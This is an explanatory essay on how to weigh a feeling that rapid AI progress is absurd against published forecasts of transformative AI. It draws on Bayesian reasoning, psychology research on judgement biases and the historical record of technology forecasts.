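# How to weigh a sense of implausibility against reasoned forecasts of transformative AI

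## What is being weighed against what?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have published forecasts of its arrival for at least a decade, and some of the latest put much of the probability within the next few years. The better ones are reasoned forecasts, published with their evidence, assumptions and steps so that others can check them. Many people who hear about these forecasts never check them, because the scenario strikes them as too strange to happen. They go on planning careers, pensions and laws as they did before. Felt implausibility is this immediate sense that the scenario is too strange, formed before any look at the argument.

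By late 2026, forecasts differed by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather use on its own than employ the best human researchers without AI. Half a year earlier, the median expert on a large panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

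These forecasts concern different systems. The panel's AGI is a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master only one occupation, so someone could consistently expect it in 2027 and AGI much later. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that some people do expect this, because they think progress beyond AI research may have to wait for data from other fields.

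The forecasts disagree even after allowing for their different thresholds. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028, meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar in ability than the panel's AGI, yet the panel's median expert gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

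### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" in this sense goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and gave a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of several ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or over half of world wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers. Or it could itself be the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. The definition doesn't require consciousness or a human range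 of abilities, so a system that excelled at a few important sciences and was useless elsewhere could qualify.

Readers tend to picture a change much smaller than the one Karnofsky means. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributes this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far more modest. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates several levels of transformation because consultants were already describing AI as transforming business, and such effects fall far short of Karnofsky's threshold. Two people can therefore agree that AI will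 be "transformative" while one means office software and the other means the largest change since farming.

Even people who do mean transformative change put dates on different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists some of them: the development of a system with given abilities, its effects in the physical world, the point when humans no longer take part in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. Epoch AI, a research group that has combined published timelines into one, warns that the reports it drew on do not all define their target the same way.

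### A timeline is a distribution

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated threshold. People quote a single year because it is easy to repeat, but different years can summarise the same distribution.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a forecast for TED-AI early in 2026 that shows how far apart they can be. (Kokotajlo's view has since moved earlier.)

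| Summary | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2028 | The single most likely year |
| Median | 2030 | Arrival is as likely before this point as after it |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | A 10% chance of arrival before it, and 10% after it or never |

The probability curve has a long tail of late years because TED-AI cannot arrive before the present, but obstacles could delay it for decades. The median is therefore later than the most likely year. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by the end of that year.

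Some newspapers have confused the most likely year in a forecast (the mode) with the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, which was the group's mode. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. When the group revised its forecasts, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported a long postponement. The AI Futures Project objects to this comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It makes Kokotajlo's forecast appear to slip by almost four years, from 2027 to the end of 2030, when his median moved by less than three. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but they overstated by how much.

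The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both views would put the probability of AGI at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and at 60% by 2065, so even odds fall somewhere between those years. Comparing 2027 directly with 2050 is misleading because they are not estimates of the same thing.

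### Three meanings of "absurd"

People weigh the forecasts against a reaction, but they seldom say exactly what they mean by it. The blogger wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction from AI and protesters against data centres seem so disconnected, and the audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products. This description combines a resemblance to fiction with a profit motive, and neither is an estimate of how likely the scenarios are.

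Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* describes the absurdity heuristic, which is judging a claim improbable because it looks unlike what one is used to. An egg that unscrambles itself, water that flows upward and a machine that thinks all look wrong on the surface, so people judge them improbable before calculating anything. Commenters on the essay noted that "absurd" has other uses.

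A sense of implausibility can stand for a probability. A speaker who means "less than one chance in a hundred" has made a bold forecast. Suppose one forecaster calls ten predictions absurd, meaning 1% each, a more cautious forecaster gives each of them 10%, and one comes true. The cautious forecaster gave that one ten times the probability. The bold forecaster did better on each of the nine that failed, but only by 99% to 90%, a factor of 1.1, which compounds over nine cases to about 2.4. Overall, the cautious forecaster assigned roughly four times as much probability to the actual results, even though the bold forecaster was right to expect nine of the ten predictions to fail.

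People can also call a claim absurd because it conflicts with everything else they believe. Someone who accepts that AI may outdo every expert by 2030 has to rethink what a degree is for and what a pension will buy. One commenter advised examining the evidence for such a claim slowly and explicitly, because the urge to dismiss it will be strong, and proceeding carefully if it holds up, because ordinary habits of thought may not work well on its implications. The conflict with other beliefs makes the claim important but has no bearing on whether it is true.

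Of these, only the surface strangeness is a feeling. The tiny probability is a forecast and needs support like any other, and strangeness alone isn't enough to support it for events far in the future. The commenter who made that point also thought surface strangeness probably deserves some weight, which seems right.

A sense of absurdity can lead to a claim that others can check. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported informal polls in which staff at the AI company Anthropic said that AI let them work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli had earlier built on a speed-up of seven, then decided that even this had "insane" implications. It would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its frontier models, and Tadepalli suspected that the researchers themselves would disagree. OpenAI had put a similar question to its own staff. The median researcher there would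 give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of an older model, which by the same reasoning implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The comparison is loose, since it concerns another company and the alternative was an older model, not the absence of AI, but the disagreement is now about the size of the speed-up.

### Where the feeling enters the calculation

Bayes' rule shows what a feeling could contribute. In its odds form it reads:

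**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Prior odds are the odds before counting a particular piece of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

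Take the claim that TED-AI will arrive by the end of 2030, and a reader who starts at 5%. A report appears that AI is speeding up AI research. The reader judges such a report four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds go from 1:19 to 4:19, which is a probability of about 17%. (The figures are invented and only the procedure matters.)

A sense of implausibility can serve as a rough prior. Without a table of past cases, the reader relies on a feeling of strangeness shaped by a lifetime's experience of how fast the world usually changes. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats "default scepticism" as a prior of this kind, because crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. On this reading, the feeling explains why the reader started at a probability of 5% rather than 50%.

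It matters which part of a forecast seems implausible. Williams breaks the forecast of imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI soon automates the building of better AI, this quickly produces far more capable systems, and the world changes very shortly after that. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their arguments count at most against the speed and the scale. A reader who finds the whole forecast fantastical may, on inspection, have no objection to the direction.

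The reader can also take a prior from elsewhere and treat the reaction "this strikes me as unbelievable" as evidence, with a likelihood ratio. The strength of the reaction matters less than how well it distinguishes true claims from false ones. Suppose the reader would find the scenario unbelievable 95% of the time if it were false, and 80% of the time if it were true, because large changes nearly always look strange in advance. The ratio is 80/95, or 0.84, and the 17% prior drops only to 15%. If the reader had better judgment and would find a true scenario unbelievable only 20% of the time, the ratio would be 0.21 and the probability would drop to about 4%, even if the reaction were just as strong.

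If a reader sets the prior at 5% because transformative AI seems strange, lowering the final estimate because it still seems strange counts the same feeling twice. This is an easy mistake to make, since the feeling doesn't go away once the reader has allowed for it.

The outside view provides a better-founded prior. It means forecasting from how a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. Somebody taking the outside view would ask how often earlier predictions of sweeping technological change came true on time. The inside view means forecasting from the workings of the case itself. Lifland and colleagues mostly take the inside view when they extend recent trends in AI research to the point where AI replaces the researchers. A sense of implausibility can be mistaken for an outside view because both draw on the past, but an outside view rests on a list of cases that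 a critic can challenge.

### The plan on the other side

People usually do this weighing to make a decision, and the same forecast can matter more or less depending on the planning horizon. A planning horizon is the time between committing to a plan and the end of the period in which it must pay off, such as a few months for a holiday or thirty years for some mortgages. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, the risk that TED-AI would arrive first was 28% for a plan that had to pay off by January 2029 and 63% for one that had until January 2033.

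Lead time is the time needed to prepare for an event. A government that needs four years to build a competent regulator cannot wait to start until the arrival of transformative AI is obvious. But it does not have to decide which year that will happen. Mowshowitz calls a plan bad if it assumes nothing decisive can happen in 2027, and equally bad if it assumes everything will and has no fallback.

A reader who finds rapid change too fantastical to plan for has three questions to answer. How strong is that feeling as evidence, given how often people have had it about claims that came true as well as claims that failed? How should one test a forecast that most people reject but whose authors have shown their reasoning? And how much should the possibility of rapid change affect a plan for next year, compared with a plan for the next thirty years?

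## Where does the feeling that a forecast is too fantastical come from?

How strongly a sense of implausibility counts as evidence depends on what causes it. Psychologists have found several habits of judgement that could make transformative AI seem unlikely whether or not it is coming. They asked people about elections, careers and epidemics, so applying the results to AI requires some inference. The same habits could make rapid change seem more likely than it is, particularly to someone who has spent months thinking about it.

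### Resemblance

People often judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles what they think of as typical, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky suggests that the absurdity heuristic may be the reverse, where people judge something improbable because it seems atypical.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested the habit of judging likelihood by similarity. They used a sketch of a student, Tom W., who was intelligent, orderly and mechanical, with little sympathy for other people and flashes of science-fiction imagination. A group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. Another group, of 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The average rankings were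 almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science.

A sketch could justify that answer if its likelihood ratio were above three, enough to overcome prior odds of three to one. But the psychology students went by resemblance even though they did not trust this sketch. It came from projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots, and the students' median estimate was that predictions from such tests would pick the right field 23% of the time.

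In a second experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a set of personality descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that it covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds should have been 5.44 times the first group's for every description, so if the first group gave a man a 50% chance, the second should have given him about 84%. The groups' average estimates were 50% and 55%. When participants had no description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. When they read about "Dick", whose description was written to fit both professions equally well, both groups answered 50%. The uninformative description led people to ignore the proportions they had used correctly without it.

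People may also judge a forecast about AI by what it resembles. Someone who first hears about machines that outwit governments may notice mainly that this sounds like a film, which can keep them from counting how often a new technology has transformed the world economy. The resemblance is weak evidence, since novelists write about things that later happen as well as things that don't. Realistic details could have the opposite effect, making a scenario seem likelier than it is because it reads like the news. Kahneman and Tversky note that the outcome that best fits a description is in many situations also the likeliest, but they object that people fail to adjust for how common the outcome is and how reliable the description is.

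### Ease of imagining

People also judge an event more likely when they can easily bring it to mind (the availability heuristic). Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record for the season.

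Earlier researchers had found that people think an event is more likely after explaining how it might happen, and attributed this to the causal links people make as they explain. Carroll found that imagining the event was enough to produce the effect, and that asking some students to explain it as well made no difference.

The same thing can happen with events that people know are rare. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder defendant who claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

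Few people can picture an ordinary day in a world where AI does all the research. Someone who has read a dozen scenarios can, and this may make such a world seem more probable to them, but neither person has learned anything about whether it will happen. Carroll's football result suggests that imagining an outcome has an inconsistent effect on how probable it seems, so this effect probably accounts for only part of the disagreement about AI. Carroll's method also suggests an easy precaution, which is to picture the opposite outcome in equal detail. An enthusiast, for example, would imagine exactly how progress stalls.

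### Compound growth

Many forecasts of rapid AI progress extend a quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor, and people are bad at judging where such quantities end up. Take the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later it reaches about 22,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria found in 1975 that people who extend a series like this by intuition behave as if they had the right rule but far too small a growth factor. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarise the result in a formula. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, people multiply by

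**α × e^(βb)**

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In this series b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the growth factor falls from 2.7 to 1.2, and the guess after five steps is about 400.

Five numbers do not determine a curve, so nobody has to assume exponential growth. But even the simplest polynomial through these five points reaches about 4,400 after five more steps, more than ten times the guess that the formula gives.

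Wagenaar and Timmers also tested whether more data would help. They showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of a curve as three, five or seven numbers, and students who saw seven gave estimates about a third as large as students who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers expected this because they thought people estimate growth from the first few differences in a series, which shrink as the points get closer together. According to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people do considerably better with falling series, so a forecast may be easier to grasp as a falling cost than as a rising capability.

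Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, warns that a seminal and still heavily cited study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed. Newer experiments therefore matter, and the Covid-19 pandemic prompted several. For *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) recruited 227 participants in March 2020, nearly all of them Swiss university students. They described a country with 974 infections and asked how many it would have after 30 days. Some participants were given the growth as a daily percentage and others as a doubling time.

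| Description of the growth | Correct answer | Median guess | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |

The error was severe for fast growth and almost absent for slow growth described by its doubling time. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. When asked how the other participants had done on the fast-growth question, 83% of those given percentages and 91% of those given doubling times thought most people's answers were too low.

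People underestimate exponential growth less when they work through the steps. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told American participants that infections were doubling every three days and asked them to estimate the number after 15 days. Those who also estimated the number at three-day intervals along the way gave final figures 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found a similarly strong bias among German students in November 2020 and reduced it with a simple explanation.

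The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes people's repeated underestimation of AI progress to "exponential blindness", which could well be part of the reason. But the experimenters fixed the growth rate in advance, and Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that the process went on uninhibited. Outside the laboratory, growth usually levels off eventually, so guessing low can be a sensible habit. Someone who finds the endpoint of an AI trend ridiculous may have got the arithmetic wrong, or may rightly doubt that the trend will last. Calculating the endpoint in steps removes the arithmetical error, but the forecaster still has to work out whether the growth can continue.

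### When intuition deserves trust

Some people's intuitions are remarkably good, even though intuition did poorly in these experiments. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, found that fire commanders usually consider a single plan, imagine how it would go, and act on it successfully. Other researchers found that neonatal nurses could spot dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses couldn't explain how. When Klein compared views in 2009 with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

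Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from earlier cases. This requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Learning depends on feedback, and they think good feedback is one of the factors that separate professions with real expertise from those without it. A burning building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs, and a fire commander soon finds out whether a judgement was right. A stock trader lacks such signs, because a stock's current price already reflects any public information that could predict its future price.

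People can't check either condition by introspection. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his conviction did not weaken. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell a correct intuition from a mistaken one by how it feels. People often feel confident because the pieces of a story fit together well, even when the evidence for them is poor.

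A transition to transformative AI fails the second condition badly. Nobody alive has watched an industrial revolution from the beginning, let alone predicted several and seen how the predictions turned out. Feedback will come once, and too late to train anyone's judgement. It is harder to say whether the process is regular enough to have valid cues, since some trends in computing have been fairly smooth, but a reader who has never had the chance to learn the cues cannot be recognising them. The feeling that such a change is too fantastical may still turn out to be right, but its strength shouldn't count for much.

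The conditions count equally against an enthusiast's feeling that change is near. Kahneman and Klein describe expertise as "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An AI engineer who has trained hundreds of models may have a well-founded sense of whether the next one will work. But the same engineer has had no practice at judging what happens to an economy once AI takes over research, and will not feel any less confident about that question.

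This criticism partly applies to reasoned forecasts too. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of experts' long-term political forecasts, which were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the environment, since large-scale history is too complex to predict. If AI is also too complex to predict, careful analysis will be as unreliable as gut feeling. But a written forecast at least lets a critic see which steps rest on regularities people have observed many times and which rest on the author's hunches.

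### When appearances mislead

The absurdity heuristic works most of the time, since most things do not fall upwards. Yudkowsky describes three cases in which it misleads.

A sense of absurdity can mislead when people know the underlying laws. A balloon that rises when released looks absurd to anyone who has only seen things fall, but someone who can calculate the lift of helium should trust the calculation. Yudkowsky's historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who sold shares in a radio telephone company. In 1913 accusers called the company a fraud because he had made the "absurd" claim that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic.

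This case gives only limited support to forecasts of rapid AI progress. We can predict what a balloon will do from the law of buoyancy, but we have no comparably strong law for AI, and a trend that has held for some years is a weaker basis for prediction. Physical laws can rule scenarios out, though. Yudkowsky notes that nothing in the 20th century, however absurd it would have seemed in the 19th, broke the conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the law as it was understood in 1850, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.

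People also sometimes ignore abstract evidence because the conclusion looks wrong. Yudkowsky's example is research suggesting that extra spending on medicine has no net effect, which people reject because it seems obvious that medicine cures. The example works only if the research is sound. Similarly, a statistical report about AI progress isn't reliable just because it offends common sense, but it is a mistake to reject it for that reason before looking at the statistics. People made a similar mistake when they focused on Tom W.'s personality and forgot how many students each field had.

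In the remaining case, surface regularities do not last for the period in question. Yudkowsky thinks the everyday rules of how the world looks and works are unstable over fifty years, so a forecast that far ahead ought to look strange. He also claims that "absurd" has a worse record as a prediction than "I don't know", but this historical claim needs its own evidence. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a prediction from the economics of AI that computers would do relatively well only at problems people could specify, with criteria for success that they could measure and easily check. This seemed reasonable given the computers of the time, but within about a decade deep learning had produced language models that do many tasks without anybody understanding the calculations inside.

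Yudkowsky's figure of fifty years is rough. One commenter objected that it leaves open which features of the world stay stable, and for how long. Nobody has a general answer. Human appetites change little over centuries, while the tools in an office can change within five years. A reader who finds a scenario strange can at least ask which regularity it breaks and how long that regularity has lasted.

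### Where to stop asking

Scott Alexander's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* raises a problem for anyone who wants to do without the absurdity heuristic. Alexander had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, mainly because it was absurd. A reader objected that many true things have sounded absurd, and Alexander conceded that he believes in some of them, including the risk from AI.

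His reply was that every argument depends on dismissing some possibility as absurd. If he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could have studied Saudi construction costs to support that assumption, but he would then have been assuming that they had no amazing construction technology hidden from the world. It is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but nobody can finish questioning all of them, so people have to trust their own judgement at some point, and it is hard to know when.

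Alexander says that in conversation, you can stop giving reasons at the first point the other side accepts. If everybody agrees that Neom is silly, nobody needs the cost estimate. But when he was young and wanted to check a book of studies that supposedly proved extrasensory perception, the sceptics he found only laughed at the idea, which didn't help him because he was looking for arguments. People disagree about AI timelines, so a sceptic who says only "that's absurd" has stopped too early. A believer who answers doubts with "just look at the trend" may also have stopped too early, if the doubt is about whether the trend will continue.

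Alexander finds it harder to say when someone thinking alone should stop. He accepts Yudkowsky's three cases but thinks they help mostly when someone else has already supplied clear facts. He offers parts of what he calls a "mediocre answer".

The most concrete test of this feeling is calibration practice, which means recording predictions with probabilities and checking how often they come true. If things that a person calls 1% likely happen a third of the time, that person is dismissing claims too soon. The test can work with fairly few predictions. If someone gives 1% to each of thirty unrelated events and those probabilities are right, the chance that three or more happen is only about 1 in 300. But most predictions that can be checked within a year are about ordinary events. Good calibration on elections and product launches shows that a person uses the word "absurd" carefully, but it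 is only weak evidence that they can judge a transition with no close precedent.

Alexander also recommends listening when a trusted person asks for a second look, even though he considers leaving the problem to others a coward's way out. This works only if the trusted person sees things differently. Nobody asks for a second look in an office where everyone finds transformative AI ridiculous, or in an AI company where everyone expects it. Alexander worries about this with his own readers, since those who already disliked Neom might count his mockery as further evidence against it. His suggestion to occasionally check something in depth, even when it seems certain, partly makes up for the lack of disagreement. A mistaken intuition feels the same as a correct one, so picking a few certainties to check regardless of how they feel is a reasonable way to find the bad ones. However, it is slow,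 and a person may never check the belief that matters.

The remedy most relevant to AI is to ask why a claim came to one's attention. If someone wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, they can simply dismiss the idea. Neom deserves more scrutiny because the Saudi government was proposing to spend $500 billion on it. To dismiss it, Alexander has to explain why a government would waste so much money, and he thinks a megalomaniac king and frightened advisers are enough to explain it.

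Applied to AI, this means asking how likely researchers would be to publish such forecasts if the forecasts were wrong. Critics can plausibly answer that company executives would make them anyway because they gain from hype. That explanation fits forecasters with nothing to sell less well, although people who expect rapid change may be more likely to take up forecasting it, and Carroll's experiment suggests that picturing it every day could strengthen their belief. Such explanations can lower the weight the forecasts deserve, but they can't show that the forecasts are false. Alexander admits that the method is close to "Bulverism", which means explaining why opponents believe something instead of showing that they are wrong. Believers can do the same by attributing every doubt to exponential blindness.

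### What a sense of implausibility can pick up

If Kahneman and Klein are right, disbelief should be most informative about the parts of a forecast that resemble things the reader has often seen succeed or fail. For most adults, those include sales pitches. Yudkowsky suspects that people are particularly sensitive to absurdity when it suggests cheating. A stranger who reports seeing a little blue man in the street seems odd, but one who promises that the little blue man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for a wallet is alarming. When a forecaster is also selling shares, suspicion is reasonable, but it is mostly evidence about the seller. De Forest's accusers distrusted him, yet he was right that voices would cross the Atlantic.

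People also learn from experience how long things take. Suppose a scenario has a new kind of robot factory going from design to full production in two months. Someone who has dealt with planning offices and building contractors has seen many such timetables fail, and saw the failures soon enough to learn from them. This person's disbelief is evidence against that step. The disbelief should weaken if the scenario gives a good reason why the usual delays would not apply, because the experience then comes from different conditions.

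Disbelief is a much poorer guide to quantities. People need arithmetic to see that ten doublings multiply something by 1,024. Disbelief is also a poor guide to whether a trend will last, which depends on what drives the trend, and to how good the evidence for a forecast is. It becomes less useful as the forecast period gets longer. Most everyday regularities survive from one year to the next, so someone who expects next year to look roughly like this one will usually be right. But that person would feel just as confident before an exceptional year as before an ordinary one, so their confidence can't be used to tell which kind is coming.

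## How often has "that is absurd" been right about technology?

People have long called new technologies absurd, and the record of those judgments can be used to test Yudkowsky's claim that "absurd" has predicted the future worse than "I don't know". In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, he compares it with "maximum entropy", which means spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, or 50% each on a yes-or-no question.

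### Famous mistakes on both sides

Examples that support him are easy to find. In October 1903, an editorial in *The New York Times* predicted that a working flying machine was one million to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew 69 days later. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", but Enrico Fermi achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. More recently, Matthews admits in *The AI people have been right a lot* to having thought that several acquaintances were making a bad bet when they built their careers around AI.

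A sceptic can draw up an equally long list of bold forecasts that failed, such as those of underwater cities and commuting by helicopter. According to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, people are right in their general impression that bold forecasts are far too optimistic, though wireless telephony and computers did better than even some insiders expected.

AI researchers made some of the best-known failed forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so the expected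 wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more careful forecast in 1988. He estimated from the workings of the retina that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He then extended the trend in computing power and concluded that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010, making human-level AI possible around then. Supercomputers did reach that speed in time, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010. It also required knowing what software to run, and Moravec had no trend from which to forecast when people would know that.

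Some of the famous failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser found that Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and that the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years was about as bold as it sounds. Muehlhauser also thinks people exaggerate this statement, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, but this defence is weaker. People can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs.

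### The missing cases

Neither list can show how often "absurd" is right, because people remember dismissals that turned out to be embarrassing and bold forecasts made by famous people. To test this fairly, someone would have to collect all the claims made at some date, without knowing how they turned out, and sort them into four groups.

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **People called it absurd** | A: remembered as a blunder | B: mostly forgotten |
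| **People did not call it absurd** | C: taken for granted | D: sometimes remembered as hype |

Yudkowsky's claim depends on the share of dismissed claims that came true. The Wright brothers and Fermi cases are two that did, but they don't show how many failed. The failures include every perpetual motion machine and miracle cure that people laughed at and then forgot. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this objection, calling his cases a highly self-selected sample. Another commenter quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at the Wright brothers, but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown.

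Using absurdity as evidence also requires counting the true claims that did not sound absurd (C) and the false claims that did not (D). The likelihood ratio divides the share of true claims that sounded absurd, A / (A + C), by the share of false claims that did, B / (B + D). No historian has counted all four groups for any period.

### What it costs to say "absurd"

Without the counts, we can still calculate how often dismissals would have to fail for Yudkowsky to be right. The logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened on each question. A perfect score is zero, and confident mistakes lower the score far more than cautious ones.

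The table extends the earlier example, in which one of ten dismissed claims comes true, by adding a person who gives each claim a 50% chance.

| Probability given | Score if the claim comes true | Score if it does not | Average if 10% come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ("absurd") | −4.61 | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| 50% ("I don't know") | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Saying "absurd" loses to saying 10%, as before, but it beats saying "I don't know". More generally, if a share *f* of the dismissed claims come true, the average score for 1% is

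**f × ln 0.01 + (1 − f) × ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01 − 4.60f**

This equals −0.69 when *f* is about 0.15, so Yudkowsky's claim is true only if more than about 15% of dismissed claims came true. The threshold is lower for more extreme dismissals. A person who means "one in a million" scores worse than someone who always says 50% once about 5% of the dismissed claims come true.

Dismissing claims by giving them a 1% probability can be a mistake even when the share that comes true is well below the 15% threshold. A cautious 10% estimate scores better once about 4% of the dismissed claims come true. Someone could therefore reject Yudkowsky's historical claim and still conclude that people who say "absurd" are usually too confident.

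Yudkowsky's claim doesn't require surface strangeness to be worthless as evidence, though one commenter read it that way. If 20% of absurd-sounding claims came true and 50% of the others did, strangeness would be useful evidence, but giving each absurd-sounding claim a 1% chance would still score worse than giving it 50%. The mistake would be setting the probability too low.

"I don't know" means 50% only when there are two possible outcomes. A forecaster with no idea which of ten rival technologies will dominate an industry would give each a 10% chance. A detailed scenario is one of many possibilities, so ignorance alone would give it a low probability, even if it didn't seem strange.

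### Grading whole lists

The best remedy for selective memory is to grade everything a forecaster published on a subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel of eight experts grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

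The experts graded the forecasts independently on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized" to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was at least the second-best, which meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45% were accurate by this standard. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst-rated.

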